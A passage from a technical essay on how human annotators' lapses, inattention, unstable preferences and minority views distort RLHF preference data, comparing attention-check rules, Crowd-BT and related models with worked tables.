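Here u(t) is what the person gains by choosing A instead of B, and c is the weight on the attention penalty. The second term penalises telling neighbouring stimuli apart, and it grows with the square of how fast p changes. Perfect performance would require p to jump from 0 to 1 at the boundary, which would make the penalty too large. The best curve either stays flat, meaning the person ignores the stimulus, or rises smoothly without ever reaching 0 or 1. Someone who fitted a standard psychometric function to the resulting choices would therefore report a lapse rate, although the model contains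 no separate guessing process.

The table gives the fits to the simulated choices mentioned in the first section, with 100 at each of 19 stimulus levels. The lapse rate ℓ is the sum of the shortfalls at the two ends of the curve.

| Payoff for a correct answer | Fitted lapse rate ℓ | Fitted sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 42% | 7.8 |
| 40 | 19% | 9.1 |
| 80 | 6% | 11.6 |
| 160 | 2% | 15.8 |

If real annotators behave this way, ℓ depends on the job as much as on the person, and estimates from one pay scheme won't carry over to another. A developer could test this by randomly varying the accuracy bonus between batches. If inattention is chosen, lapses should fall and sensitivity should rise as the bonus grows, while slips of the finger should depend much less on pay. Attention checks may also underestimate ℓ on ordinary queries, because annotators who can recognise the checks and expect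 a penalty for failing them have a reason to read them more carefully than other queries.

### Errors that come in runs

Studies of mice suggest that lapses often aren't independent of one another. The studies use hidden Markov models, which assume that an animal is in one of a few unobserved states, each with its own choice curve, and sometimes switches between them. *Temporal regularities shape perceptual decisions and striatal dopamine signals* fitted two states and found that the stimulus strongly influenced choices in one and had little influence in the other. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* analysed 123 mice and favoured four states, two engaged and two disengaged. *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* reports that mice switched between several performance states in both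 a listening and a viewing task.

Someone who labels replies for hours plausibly has good and bad stretches, though data from mice doing perceptual tasks can't establish how often paid annotators disengage. Suppose one annotator lapses independently on 10% of queries, and another is attentive 90% of the time but guesses on every query during disengaged stretches averaging 50 queries. With β = 1 and a gap of 6, both get about 95% of easy queries right. After an error, though, the chance of getting the next easy query wrong is 5% for the first annotator and 47% for the second.

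Runs also make the lapse rate harder to estimate. If a developer spreads 100 attention checks evenly over 1,000 queries, the standard error of ℓ is about 0.04 for the first annotator and 0.09 for the second. A formula that assumes independent lapses would give 0.04 for both.

Disengaged annotators may also be biased rather than guess at random. In the four-state analysis, the disengaged mice had pronounced biases. An annotator who always clicks on the left option gets half the easy queries wrong if the positions are random, just like someone who flips coins. But this annotator will repeat an answer if the query appears again in the same order, and contradict it if the order is reversed.

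### Exploration

In *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, Sashank Pisupati and colleagues propose that some lapses are deliberate. Their 17 rats judged whether clicks, flashes or both came faster than 12.5 times a second, and earned a drop of water for each correct choice. The lapse rate was 21% with clicks alone, 17% with flashes alone and 6% with both.

Pisupati and colleagues tested whether two signals simply hold a rat's attention better than one. They mixed in "neutral" trials, in which the clicks varied but the flashes always came 12 times a second, too close to the boundary to be much help. These trials were as noticeable as those with matching clicks and flashes, so inattention should have caused equally many lapses on both, but the rats lapsed more on the neutral trials. A model of exploration, in which a rat that is unsure what its actions are worth sometimes tries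 the one that seems worse, fitted both the pooled data and individual rats better than inattention did. When the researchers changed the reward for one action, only the lapses associated with that action changed, as the exploration model predicts.

This is strong evidence against a constant lapse rate in these rats. It also shows a risk in sharing one lapse rate across conditions, as Palamedes does by default. The rats seemed to combine sight and sound better than is theoretically possible when the fit used a shared rate, but their performance matched the theoretical optimum when each condition had its own rate.

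The case for exploration is much weaker for annotators than for the rats. The rats learned from the result of every choice, but annotators seldom find out whether an answer was right, so they have little to gain by trying the worse option. Exploration is more plausible when annotators earn a bonus for matching a standard they are still working out. In that case, errors should become rarer with practice and respond to changes in the bonus.

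### Working conditions might change preferences

An annotator's state could also change what they prefer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that sustained stress may lead people to favour replies that offer immediate emotional validation. The paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for auditing it, but no data from raters. The evidence of strain it cites comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, not from people comparing replies.

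In one model, a fraction f of answers comes from raters in an altered state, which changes their probability of choosing a given reply by δ. The overall probability then changes by fδ. With illustrative values of f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53% to 47%. If those raters flipped coins instead, the split would stay even. Collecting more answers would only make a reward model's estimate of the 53% more precise, because the errors all favor the same reply.

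The authors suggest looking for answers that drift within a session, or that change as distressing prompts make up more of a rater's recent work. If answers stay stable after accounting for the topic, the language model and the instructions, that would count against the hypothesis. Their most direct test is whether raters increasingly favour validating replies as they see more distressing content, but this needs records that only the companies hold.

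### Swapped answers that people defend

Some annotators may have no firm preference to report. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with choice blindness, a method in which people choose an option and the researcher then secretly presents a different one as their choice. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies. On four of the pairs, they were then shown the reply they had rejected, told they had selected it, and asked to explain why.

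Participants explicitly objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, they praised the other reply as "specific and accurate", although it described Lucifer as a planet.

This doesn't mean that 91% of the original choices were lapses, because the swap came after the choice and participants couldn't see the two replies side by side again. Some wrote reasons that fitted the reply they had actually chosen, which suggests that they remembered something about it. Wu argues that people who notice a swap without objecting still corrupt the training signal, but an ordinary annotation platform records the original choice without swapping anything. The experiment does show that a fluent explanation is poor evidence that an annotator compared the replies carefully,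 since people could explain choices they hadn't made. To measure how stable the choices were, a researcher would need to ask participants to repeat the same comparison.

In a separate experiment, Wu randomly reversed labels before training reward models. Reversing 10% of them, equivalent to ℓ = 0.2, lowered accuracy at picking the preferred reply by only 0.9 percentage points. The average reward gap between preferred and rejected replies halved when about 16% of labels were wrong for a small model, or 33% for a larger one. This supports the earlier argument that lapses shrink reward gaps long before they change which reply scores higher.

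### Different scores for the same reply

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many annotations don't reflect genuine preferences. They looked for pairs of very similar items scored by the same person, and called the two scores inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. The scores were inconsistent for 136 of 683 pairs (20%) in PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot replies, and for 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is.

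In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt, the reply and the language model were identical. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 as *non-attitudes*, where a person gives an answer without having an opinion, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. They attributed only four to measurement problems, such as careless reading.

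These categories are less informative about lapses than they appear. The classification relied partly on content, so inconsistent scores for a greeting counted as non-attitudes, but someone clicking at random would also have scored the greeting inconsistently. The data are also ratings, not comparisons. A person who scores two replies 60 and 80 one day and 40 and 60 the next is inconsistent by this definition, yet prefers the same reply both times.

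In response to the suggestion that inattention explains their findings, Ghafouri and colleagues say that inconsistencies depend on wording and content, and persist among people who pass attention checks. The attention checks are weak evidence because someone with a high lapse rate can still pass a few of them. A perfect score on 16 checks is compatible with ℓ as high as 41%. The dependence on wording is stronger evidence, since random answers shouldn't depend on wording. In PluriHarms, 17% of ratings of prompts with equivalent meanings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to maximise its power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. An unstable preference could explain this, but so could hidden difficulty, because the second request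 sounds more like ordinary engineering.

They also found that less consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and that filtering out the most inconsistent ones changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They take this as evidence against symmetric noise around a true value. But random clicking on a bounded scale isn't symmetric, because it pulls ratings towards the middle. It would therefore lower the average wherever attentive people give mostly high scores.

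People can also hold stable preferences that differ from the developer's. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Each can be consistent and still give the wrong answer to comparisons the other finds easy.

### What repeated queries reveal

Repeating the query is the simplest way to separate several of these explanations. Suppose an annotator has just given the wrong answer to a query with a gap of 6. The table shows the chance of another wrong answer if β is normally 1 and the annotator doesn't remember the query. The first two rows use the two annotators from the example about runs of errors. The third assumes a difference so hard to notice that answers split evenly.

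| Cause of the first error | Repeated at once | Repeated another day | Repeated another day, with the difference pointed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent lapses, ℓ = 0.1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Disengaged stretches | 47% | 5% | 5% |
| Hidden difference | 50% | 50% | under 1% |
| Stable but different preference | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

In practice, people may recognise a repeated query and give the same answer to seem consistent, which would make a lapse look like a real preference. Pointing out a difference between the replies can also tell annotators which answer the developer wants. It would be better to point to the relevant passages in both replies without saying which reply is preferable.

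Repeating a single query isn't enough to identify two of the explanations. Chosen inattention looks like ordinary lapses until the stakes change. Someone with no opinion on an "easy" query will keep splitting their answers, just as they would if the difference between the options were hard to see, but pointing out the difference won't make their answers more consistent.

### Response times

A quick, confident choice suggests a larger gap than a slow one. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, make this precise with a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence accumulates noisily until it reaches a boundary for one option or the other. The average speed of accumulation is the reward gap. Let z be +1 when the person chooses A and −1 when they choose B, and let t be the response time. With the boundaries at ±1/2,

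Δ = (average of z) / (2 × average of t).

Choices alone become uninformative when the gap is large. In this model, as the gap grows from 6 to 10, accuracy rises only from 99.8% to nearly 100%, while the average time falls by 40%, from 0.083 to 0.050 in the model's units.

Sun and colleagues trained a small language model, GPT-2, to predict a person's choices from a few examples. In simulations with a new kind of person, adding response times raised its accuracy from 69% to 88%. In real choices between gambles over foods, made by 42 people, adding them raised accuracy from 63% to 71% when the model had 16 examples from each new group. These results suggest that response times carry information about preferences beyond the choices themselves, at least for short, simple decisions.

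The paper's claim that adaptation from choices alone is fundamentally impossible is too strong. The proof covers only a simplified transformer that applies a fixed linear rule to averaged answers. Under the paper's assumptions, ordinary logistic regression would recover the reward from enough choices.

The drift-diffusion model also leaves out lapses, and their effect on the estimated gap depends on how long they take. Suppose the true gap is 6 and the lapse rate ℓ is 0.1. Estimating the gap from choices alone would give 2.90. The formula with response times gives 5.6 if each lapse is a quick click that takes 0.05, but only 2.6 if the annotator gets distracted and takes 1.0, four times as long as for a tie. A developer would therefore need to model how long lapses take as well as how often they occur.

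Response times can also help explain individual errors. In the drift-diffusion model, right and wrong answers to the same query take equally long on average. An annotator whose errors are much faster than their correct answers may be clicking without reading, while unusually slow errors could mean distraction or a difficult judgement. For long replies, the developer must first account for reading time, which may vary far more than the time spent deciding. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times may be hard to measure reliably. In the survey by Chapman and colleagues, a relationship that appeared when people were selected by the consistency of their choices did not appear when they were selected by response time.

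### Gaze

Gaze could show more directly what an annotator missed. In the tilted-bar experiment that Xing reanalysed, looking at one bar for a second longer than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, almost as large as the increase from one full step in the true gap. Gaze may influence the choice, but people may also look longer at the option they already prefer, and these data can't separate the two effects.

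For chatbot replies, an eye tracker could record whether the annotator ever looked at the sentence containing a serious mistake. If they never looked at it, they can't have judged the mistake unimportant. A long look is harder to interpret, since someone can read a false sentence carefully without realising it is false.

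## How should these estimates be used to check annotators?

Many crowdsourcing platforms check workers against reference answers, which *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes as the default approach. This check usually produces an agreement rate, the share of queries on which a worker picked the reference answer. The rate combines noise and lapses, so two workers can have the same rate even if one's errors come mainly from noise and the other's mainly from lapses.

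Suppose a distracted annotator has β = 2 and ℓ = 0.3, while an imprecise one has β = 0.71 and never lapses. The table gives the share of queries on which each picks the better option.

| Queries | Distracted (β = 2, ℓ = 0.3) | Imprecise (β = 0.71, ℓ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap of 1 | 77% | 67% |
| Gap of 4 | 85% | 94% |
| Equal numbers of both | 81% | 81% |
| Four in five at a gap of 1 | 78% | 73% |
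| Four in five at a gap of 4 | 83% | 89% |

The two annotators have the same agreement rate when they receive equal numbers of queries at the two gaps. With other mixtures, one or the other has a higher rate, so an agreement rate also depends on which queries a person received. Active querying makes this worse because its queries tend to get harder as the learner improves, so someone who joins a project late will look less reliable than someone who was there at the start.

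The distracted annotator can already tell close replies apart but doesn't do so every time. Shorter sessions, breaks, better pay or a warning could help. A warning wouldn't help the imprecise annotator, who reads everything and still can't see the difference, but clearer guidelines, worked examples, more time or a more familiar subject might. In the meantime, the distracted annotator is more useful for close pairs, and the imprecise annotator for pairs that are further apart. At a gap of 1, the distracted annotator's answer is 3.3-to-1 evidence for the chosen option and the imprecise annotator's is 2-to-1. At a gap of 4, the ratios are 5.7 to 1 and 17 to 1.

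If these were the only two problems a person could have and the learner knew the gaps, it would need roughly 70 to 90 answers from the equal mixture to favour the right one by 20 to 1.

### What ten attention checks can show

Attention checks detect only lapses. An annotator fails one with probability λ = ℓ/2, provided the query is easy. The table shows the share of annotators that each of three possible rules would reject.

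| Rule for rejection | ℓ = 0.1 | ℓ = 0.2 | ℓ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 failure in 10 checks | 40% | 65% | 94% |
| At least 2 failures in 10 checks | 9% | 26% | 76% |
| At least 6 failures in 40 checks | 1% | 21% | 96% |

The strictest rule, which allows no failures, removes 40% of annotators who guess on only a tenth of queries and still passes 6% of those who guess on half. Allowing one failure keeps most of the good annotators but also passes about a quarter of the bad ones. Only a longer test reliably keeps the good annotators and removes the bad ones.

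Good annotators usually outnumber bad ones, which makes strict rules even less attractive. Suppose nine in ten annotators have ℓ = 0.1 and the rest have ℓ = 0.5. If a rule rejects anyone who fails at least one of ten checks, about four in five of the people it rejects will be good annotators. By Bayes' rule, someone who fails exactly one check has a 94% chance of being good. The chance falls to 70% after two failures and 27% after three.

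Measuring an annotator's lapse rate takes far more checks than sorting annotators into two groups. To estimate a lapse rate λ near 0.05 with a standard error of 0.01, a developer needs 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² = 475 easy queries. At half a minute each, these take about four hours to answer and are almost useless for training the reward model. That much time is hard to justify for each annotator, but pooling answers across annotators can give a decent estimate of the workforce's average lapse rate.

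The number of checks can also depend on each annotator's results. In the example, each failure multiplies the odds that the annotator is careless by 5, and each pass multiplies them by 0.79. A new annotator starts with odds of 9 to 1 of being good, so four passes in a row raise those odds above 20 to 1. Someone who fails early gets more checks, and a careless annotator needs about 26 on average before the odds of carelessness reach 20 to 1. This concentrates the checks on annotators whose reliability is uncertain. Those who pass should still get some checks, since attention may come and go in long stretches.

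### Checks that annotators recognise

All of this assumes that people treat checks like any other query. Suppose an annotator with a lapse rate of ℓ = 0.5 recognises 60% of the checks and answers those carefully. The failure rate drops from 25% to 10%, so the estimated lapse rate is 0.2 instead of 0.5, and the chance of passing ten checks rises from 6% to 35%. A developer could look for this by mixing conspicuous and disguised checks. If people do much better on the conspicuous ones, those scores are a poor measure of their ordinary work.

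Annotators are least likely to spot a check that is an ordinary query. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, suggest treating a pair as a reference query if more than ten annotators have ranked it and at least 90% of them agree. This requires no extra queries, but 90% agreement is low for an attention check. If the true rate of agreement is 90%, a typical annotator fails one time in ten and will appear to guess on a fifth of queries. With β = 1 and ℓ = 0.1, half of those failures would come from noise rather than lapses. A developer who uses such pairs should compare each annotator's failure rate with the overall rate observed on the same pairs, not with zero.

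### Estimating reliability from ordinary answers

A model can also judge annotators by how well their ordinary answers fit everyone else's. Chen and colleagues did this in 2013 with Crowd-BT, which gives each annotator a quality η, the probability of agreeing with the true preference. The chance of choosing A is

ησ(Δ) + (1 − η)σ(−Δ).

Substituting η = 1 − ℓ/2 turns this into the choice model with lapses and β fixed at 1 for every annotator. An annotator with η = 0.5 guesses on every comparison, so the model ignores their answers. If η is below 0.5, the model treats each answer as evidence for the option the annotator rejected.

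To fit the model, Chen and colleagues first estimate the item scores as if every annotator were perfect. They then alternate between estimating each annotator's η with the scores fixed and re-estimating the scores with the η values fixed. In simulations with 100 items and 100 annotators, the estimated qualities correlated with the true ones at about 0.95. This test was favourable because the simulated annotators differed enormously in quality and erred at the same rate on close and obvious pairs, so there was no noise to confuse with lapses.

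The initial estimates of annotator quality matter when most annotators are bad. In simulations with an average η of one third, Crowd-BT ordered 11% of pairs correctly. When it started from a rough estimate of each annotator's quality, based on five reference pairs, it ordered 90% correctly. Without an outside reference, the model can't distinguish a crowd that is mostly wrong from one that is mostly right with a few wrong dissenters.

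The obvious alternative is a model that gives each annotator a different β instead of a different η. Shejole and colleagues fit one to the same kind of data, without reference answers. The two models can be compared on two data sets, one in which annotators judged which passage was harder to read and one in which they judged which face was older. The figures are the share of pairs ordered correctly.

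| Model | How annotators differ | Passages, Chen and colleagues | Passages, Shejole and colleagues | Faces, Shejole and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | not at all | 68.2% | 68.0% | 79.0% |
| Separate β | sensitivity | 68.6% | 69.6% | 79.2% |
| Crowd-BT | errors at any gap | 69.8% | 70.0% | 79.2% |

Crowd-BT has a small lead on the passages, which is consistent with workers differing more in lapses than in sensitivity. But both analyses use essentially the same answers, about 20 per person, and the models also differ in how they are fitted. For the faces, the data set's creators had already removed workers who failed pairs with large age gaps, so modelling reliability unsurprisingly added only 0.2 points.

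Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers to the face data, up to 44% of the workforce. Some guessed, some favoured one side of the screen and some deliberately gave the wrong answer. Models with a separate β per person held up best, followed by Crowd-BT, while plain Bradley–Terry got much worse. This is good evidence for modelling reliability in an unscreened crowd. The gains on the original data were modest, but they are weaker evidence against modelling reliability than they seem, because the scores measure only the order of the items, and lapses distort the sizes of the gaps between items more than their order.

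None of these models estimates β and ℓ separately, so they can't be used to tell which remedy an annotator needs. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for judging emotion, is a current example with the same limitation. It fits one reliability coefficient per annotator for each emotional dimension and perspective, with a prior that favours fairly reliable people. The paper warns that the coefficient is a model estimate, not an independent measure of accuracy.

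### Ordinary users as annotators

Chatbot companies also collect comparisons from their users. ChatGPT, for example, occasionally shows two replies and asks which is better. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that attention checks don't work here, because the platform doesn't choose what people ask. They propose generating one reply with a stronger model and the other with a weaker one. A user who reads the replies should prefer the stronger model's more often, while one who clicks at random should show no preference.

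Let μ be the probability that an attentive user prefers model A's reply. A user with attentiveness η, which here equals 1 − ℓ, picks that reply with probability

1/2 + η(μ − 1/2).

The model uses only how often each user chose A, and no information about the prompts or replies. Its fitting algorithm starts with an initial estimate of how attentiveness varies across users. It computes a posterior for each user's η, uses those posteriors to improve the estimate, and repeats until the estimates converge. The developer can then keep only the users who are probably attentive enough.

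Choices alone can't separate η from μ. A user who picks A 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ = 0.6, or could be guessing on 80% of queries with μ = 1. Cai and Li therefore assume that μ is known and the same for everyone, and suggest estimating it from a few tens of expert labels. With 30 labels and μ = 0.74, the standard error would be 0.08, enough to shift every estimate of η by about a third. An error in μ doesn't change the ranking of users, so it matters less for removing the worst fifth than for applying a fixed threshold.

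Assuming the same μ for everyone is riskier. Suppose one user asks questions that both models answer almost equally well, so their μ is 0.6. If the algorithm assumes 0.74, it will estimate their η at 0.42 even if they never lapse.

Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each. They used DPO to train a language model on each of three sets of labels: all the labels, those from the 80% of users who seemed most attentive, and a set filtered by the users' true attentiveness. The table gives each trained model's win rate over the original model.

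| Models that wrote the replies | μ | All labels | Filtered by estimate | Filtered by true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and itself | 0.5 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

Filtering captured more than half of the possible gain when the models differed, but none when they were the same. A moderate difference worked as well as a huge one, which is encouraging because weak replies make poor training data. Keeping 80% worked best when most users were attentive, and a stricter filter worked better when fewer were.

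The users' "attentive" choices were always the replies that a reward model scored higher. Real users also make noisy choices, and some will like the weaker model's style. The experiment shows that filtering helps when the assumptions hold, but leaves open the harder question of whether it helps when they don't.

### Choosing who answers which query

An active learner can choose the annotator along with the query. The active version of Crowd-BT scores every combination of two items and one annotator, and picks the one with the largest expected information gain. This gain includes information about the annotator, multiplied by a weight γ. When γ is high, the learner tests annotators on pairs whose order is already clear from the data, which are in effect attention checks.

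In simulations with a mixed crowd, accuracy with γ = 0 rose quickly and then fell, because the learner had sent many queries to bad annotators without identifying them. With γ = 30, it used so many queries testing annotators that it learned the ranking slowly. A value of 5 worked well and clearly beat random selection. But when nearly everyone was reliable, a γ of 0 or 1 was best. Chen and colleagues suggest starting with a high γ and halving it after each quarter of the budget.

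The method reportedly reached 90% of the best accuracy on the reading data with 3% of the labels. That is an accuracy of only about 63%, and guessing would give 50%.

In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) found that a less sensitive annotator is sometimes the better choice. Suppose the learner is already fairly sure that A beats B and wants to know by how much. A perfectly accurate annotator is useless here, because they would pick A whatever the size of the gap. Someone who sometimes picks B reveals how close the two are. Barnett and colleagues found that a lower β was more informative when the learner's belief about the gap was narrow and lopsided, and a higher β when the belief was broad or evenly balanced.

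One simulation used 21 annotators with known β values from 0 to 4, who compared randomly chosen restaurants. Choosing the annotator by expected improvement beat choosing the most sensitive one every time. The best annotator's β started high, while the learner was estimating which features were good or bad, and fell as it began estimating how much they mattered.

The Fisher information from the earlier section on choosing comparisons gives the size of the effect. If a gap is close to 4, the best annotator for measuring it has a β of about 0.6, and one answer from them carries about 20 times as much information about the gap's size as an answer from someone with β = 2. But this advantage depends on having to ask about that pair directly. If replies of intermediate quality are available, the annotator with β = 2 can do almost as well by splitting the same number of answers across three comparisons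 with gaps of about 1.3. And if the learner can find near-ties between very different options, higher sensitivity always helps.

The argument also applies only to noise, because a lapse replaces the answer with a coin flip, which adds no information however large or small the gap between the options. A learner that combines both kinds of error in a single accuracy score could therefore select annotators who are distracted rather than noisy.

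Later work drops some of the simplifications. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) estimates each β instead of assuming it, and weighs the cost of asking each person against the value of the answer. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) chooses conversations and annotators together and lets reliability vary with the context. It uses D-optimality, which favours the queries that together most reduce the volume of uncertainty about the reward.

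In their 2026 review, Liu and colleagues consider a single β per person restrictive, since someone can be reliable on one kind of prompt and unreliable on another. They describe newer models in which β depends on the context or on the annotator's background. These models, as they present them, have no separate lapse rate ℓ. Adding one would matter for choosing annotators because a high ℓ is never useful, unlike a low β, which sometimes is.

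### Excluding, down-weighting or retraining

When an annotator lapses often, the case for buying no new answers from them is much stronger than the case for discarding their old ones. On near-ties, an answer from someone with lapse rate ℓ carries (1 − ℓ)² times as much information as it would if they never lapsed. This is 25% for ℓ = 0.5 and 81% for ℓ = 0.1, so at the same pay, each unit of information costs more than three times as much from the annotator with ℓ = 0.5. Answers the developer has already paid for still have some value if the loss accounts for lapses.

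If the loss doesn't account for lapses, excluding careless annotators helps only partly. In the workforce where a tenth of annotators have ℓ = 0.5 and the rest have ℓ = 0.1, the average lapse rate is 0.14, which limits the learned log-odds to 2.59. Removing every careless annotator raises the limit to only 2.94, because the good annotators lapse too.

Down-weighting keeps more of the data than discarding does, but the weight should reflect annotator reliability rather than how close the two replies are. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* gives each comparison a weight that rises with the agreement among reliable annotators, so a 5–0 vote counts for more than a 3–2 vote. This protects against training confidently on a doubtful label. However, attentive people also split 3–2 when two replies are close, and close comparisons are the most informative about small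 gaps. A Bradley–Terry model given all five votes would already learn a small gap from a 3–2 split.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) instead gives each comparison a weight between 0 and 1. Giving all of a person's answers a weight of 1 − ℓ/2 would reproduce the lapse model. Weights below 1/2 make the learner favour the option the person rejected. This could correct answers caused by a misread instruction or a swapped button, but it risks overruling people, as does the method in *When Human Preferences Flip*.

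Retraining makes sense when β is low and ℓ is not, as with the imprecise annotator. If it works, β should rise while ℓ stays about the same. If ℓ falls instead, the annotator was probably just paying more attention after being singled out. Before retraining anyone, a developer should check whether many people do badly on the same type of query, since the instructions may be at fault. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly would exclude or down-weight answers that reflect no opinion, but improve the questions when people's answers depend on the wording.

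Changing when people work is another option. Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, reduced errors by assigning queries based on annotators' mood and fatigue as well as their past accuracy. The annotators were simulated, with the effects of mood and fatigue built in, so how much this would help with real annotators is still unknown.

Published work from 2025 and 2026 offers little help with setting the thresholds. Cai and Li mention that companies can monitor hired annotators in various ways, and Shejole and colleagues describe reference questions as standard, but neither paper reports any company's pass marks. Developers could easily publish their pass marks and the number of annotators they remove.

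### Careless or in the minority?

Any check based on agreement can mistake an unusual opinion for carelessness. Suppose an attentive annotator disagrees with the majority on a fifth of queries, all with large gaps, and agrees on the rest. Crowd-BT would give them an η of about 0.8, the same as someone who guesses on 40% of queries. If they disagreed on most queries, as could happen in a project about a single contested topic, η would fall below 0.5 and the model would count their answers as votes for the majority's view. Shejole and colleagues' model would do the same by giving them a negative β.

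If even one attention check in ten depends on taste, such as whether a long reply is better than a short one, the strictest rule in the earlier table removes every attentive annotator with the less common taste.

Checks should have answers that don't depend on the annotator's values. For example, one of the two replies could answer a different question, or the replies could be identical except that one contains a sum that is plainly wrong. Such checks can work well with the face data, because each person's age is on record and a large age gap is not a matter of opinion. With 20 such checks, an attentive annotator who disagrees with most others should pass them all, while someone who guesses on 40% of queries has about a 1% chance of doing so.

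I find this reply convincing for lapses, but such checks need to be written carefully, because a "plain" mistake may be obvious only to people with a certain education or first language.

A check whose answer doesn't depend on values is less useful for estimating sensitivity, because it can't show how well someone distinguishes two tactful replies. An estimate of β from ordinary answers still measures agreement with the fitted reward. Low β is therefore a poor reason to remove anyone from a project about contested questions, unless the model lets groups of annotators have different rewards. Liu and colleagues point out that the developer has to decide whether to estimate an average preference, a subgroup's or each person's before it is clear which disagreements are errors.

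Balancing the workforce by demographic group doesn't remove the risk either, because an exclusion rule can evidently change what a workforce collectively prefers while leaving its make-up much the same. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in annotators' consistency, yet filtering by consistency still changed many majority verdicts about harm.

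A developer can check whether an exclusion rule removes opinions along with careless answers by fitting the reward with and without the excluded annotators. Removing random answers should widen the large reward gaps between replies and mostly preserve their order. If replies on a contested topic switch order, the rule has probably removed opinions too, and someone should read the excluded answers before discarding them.
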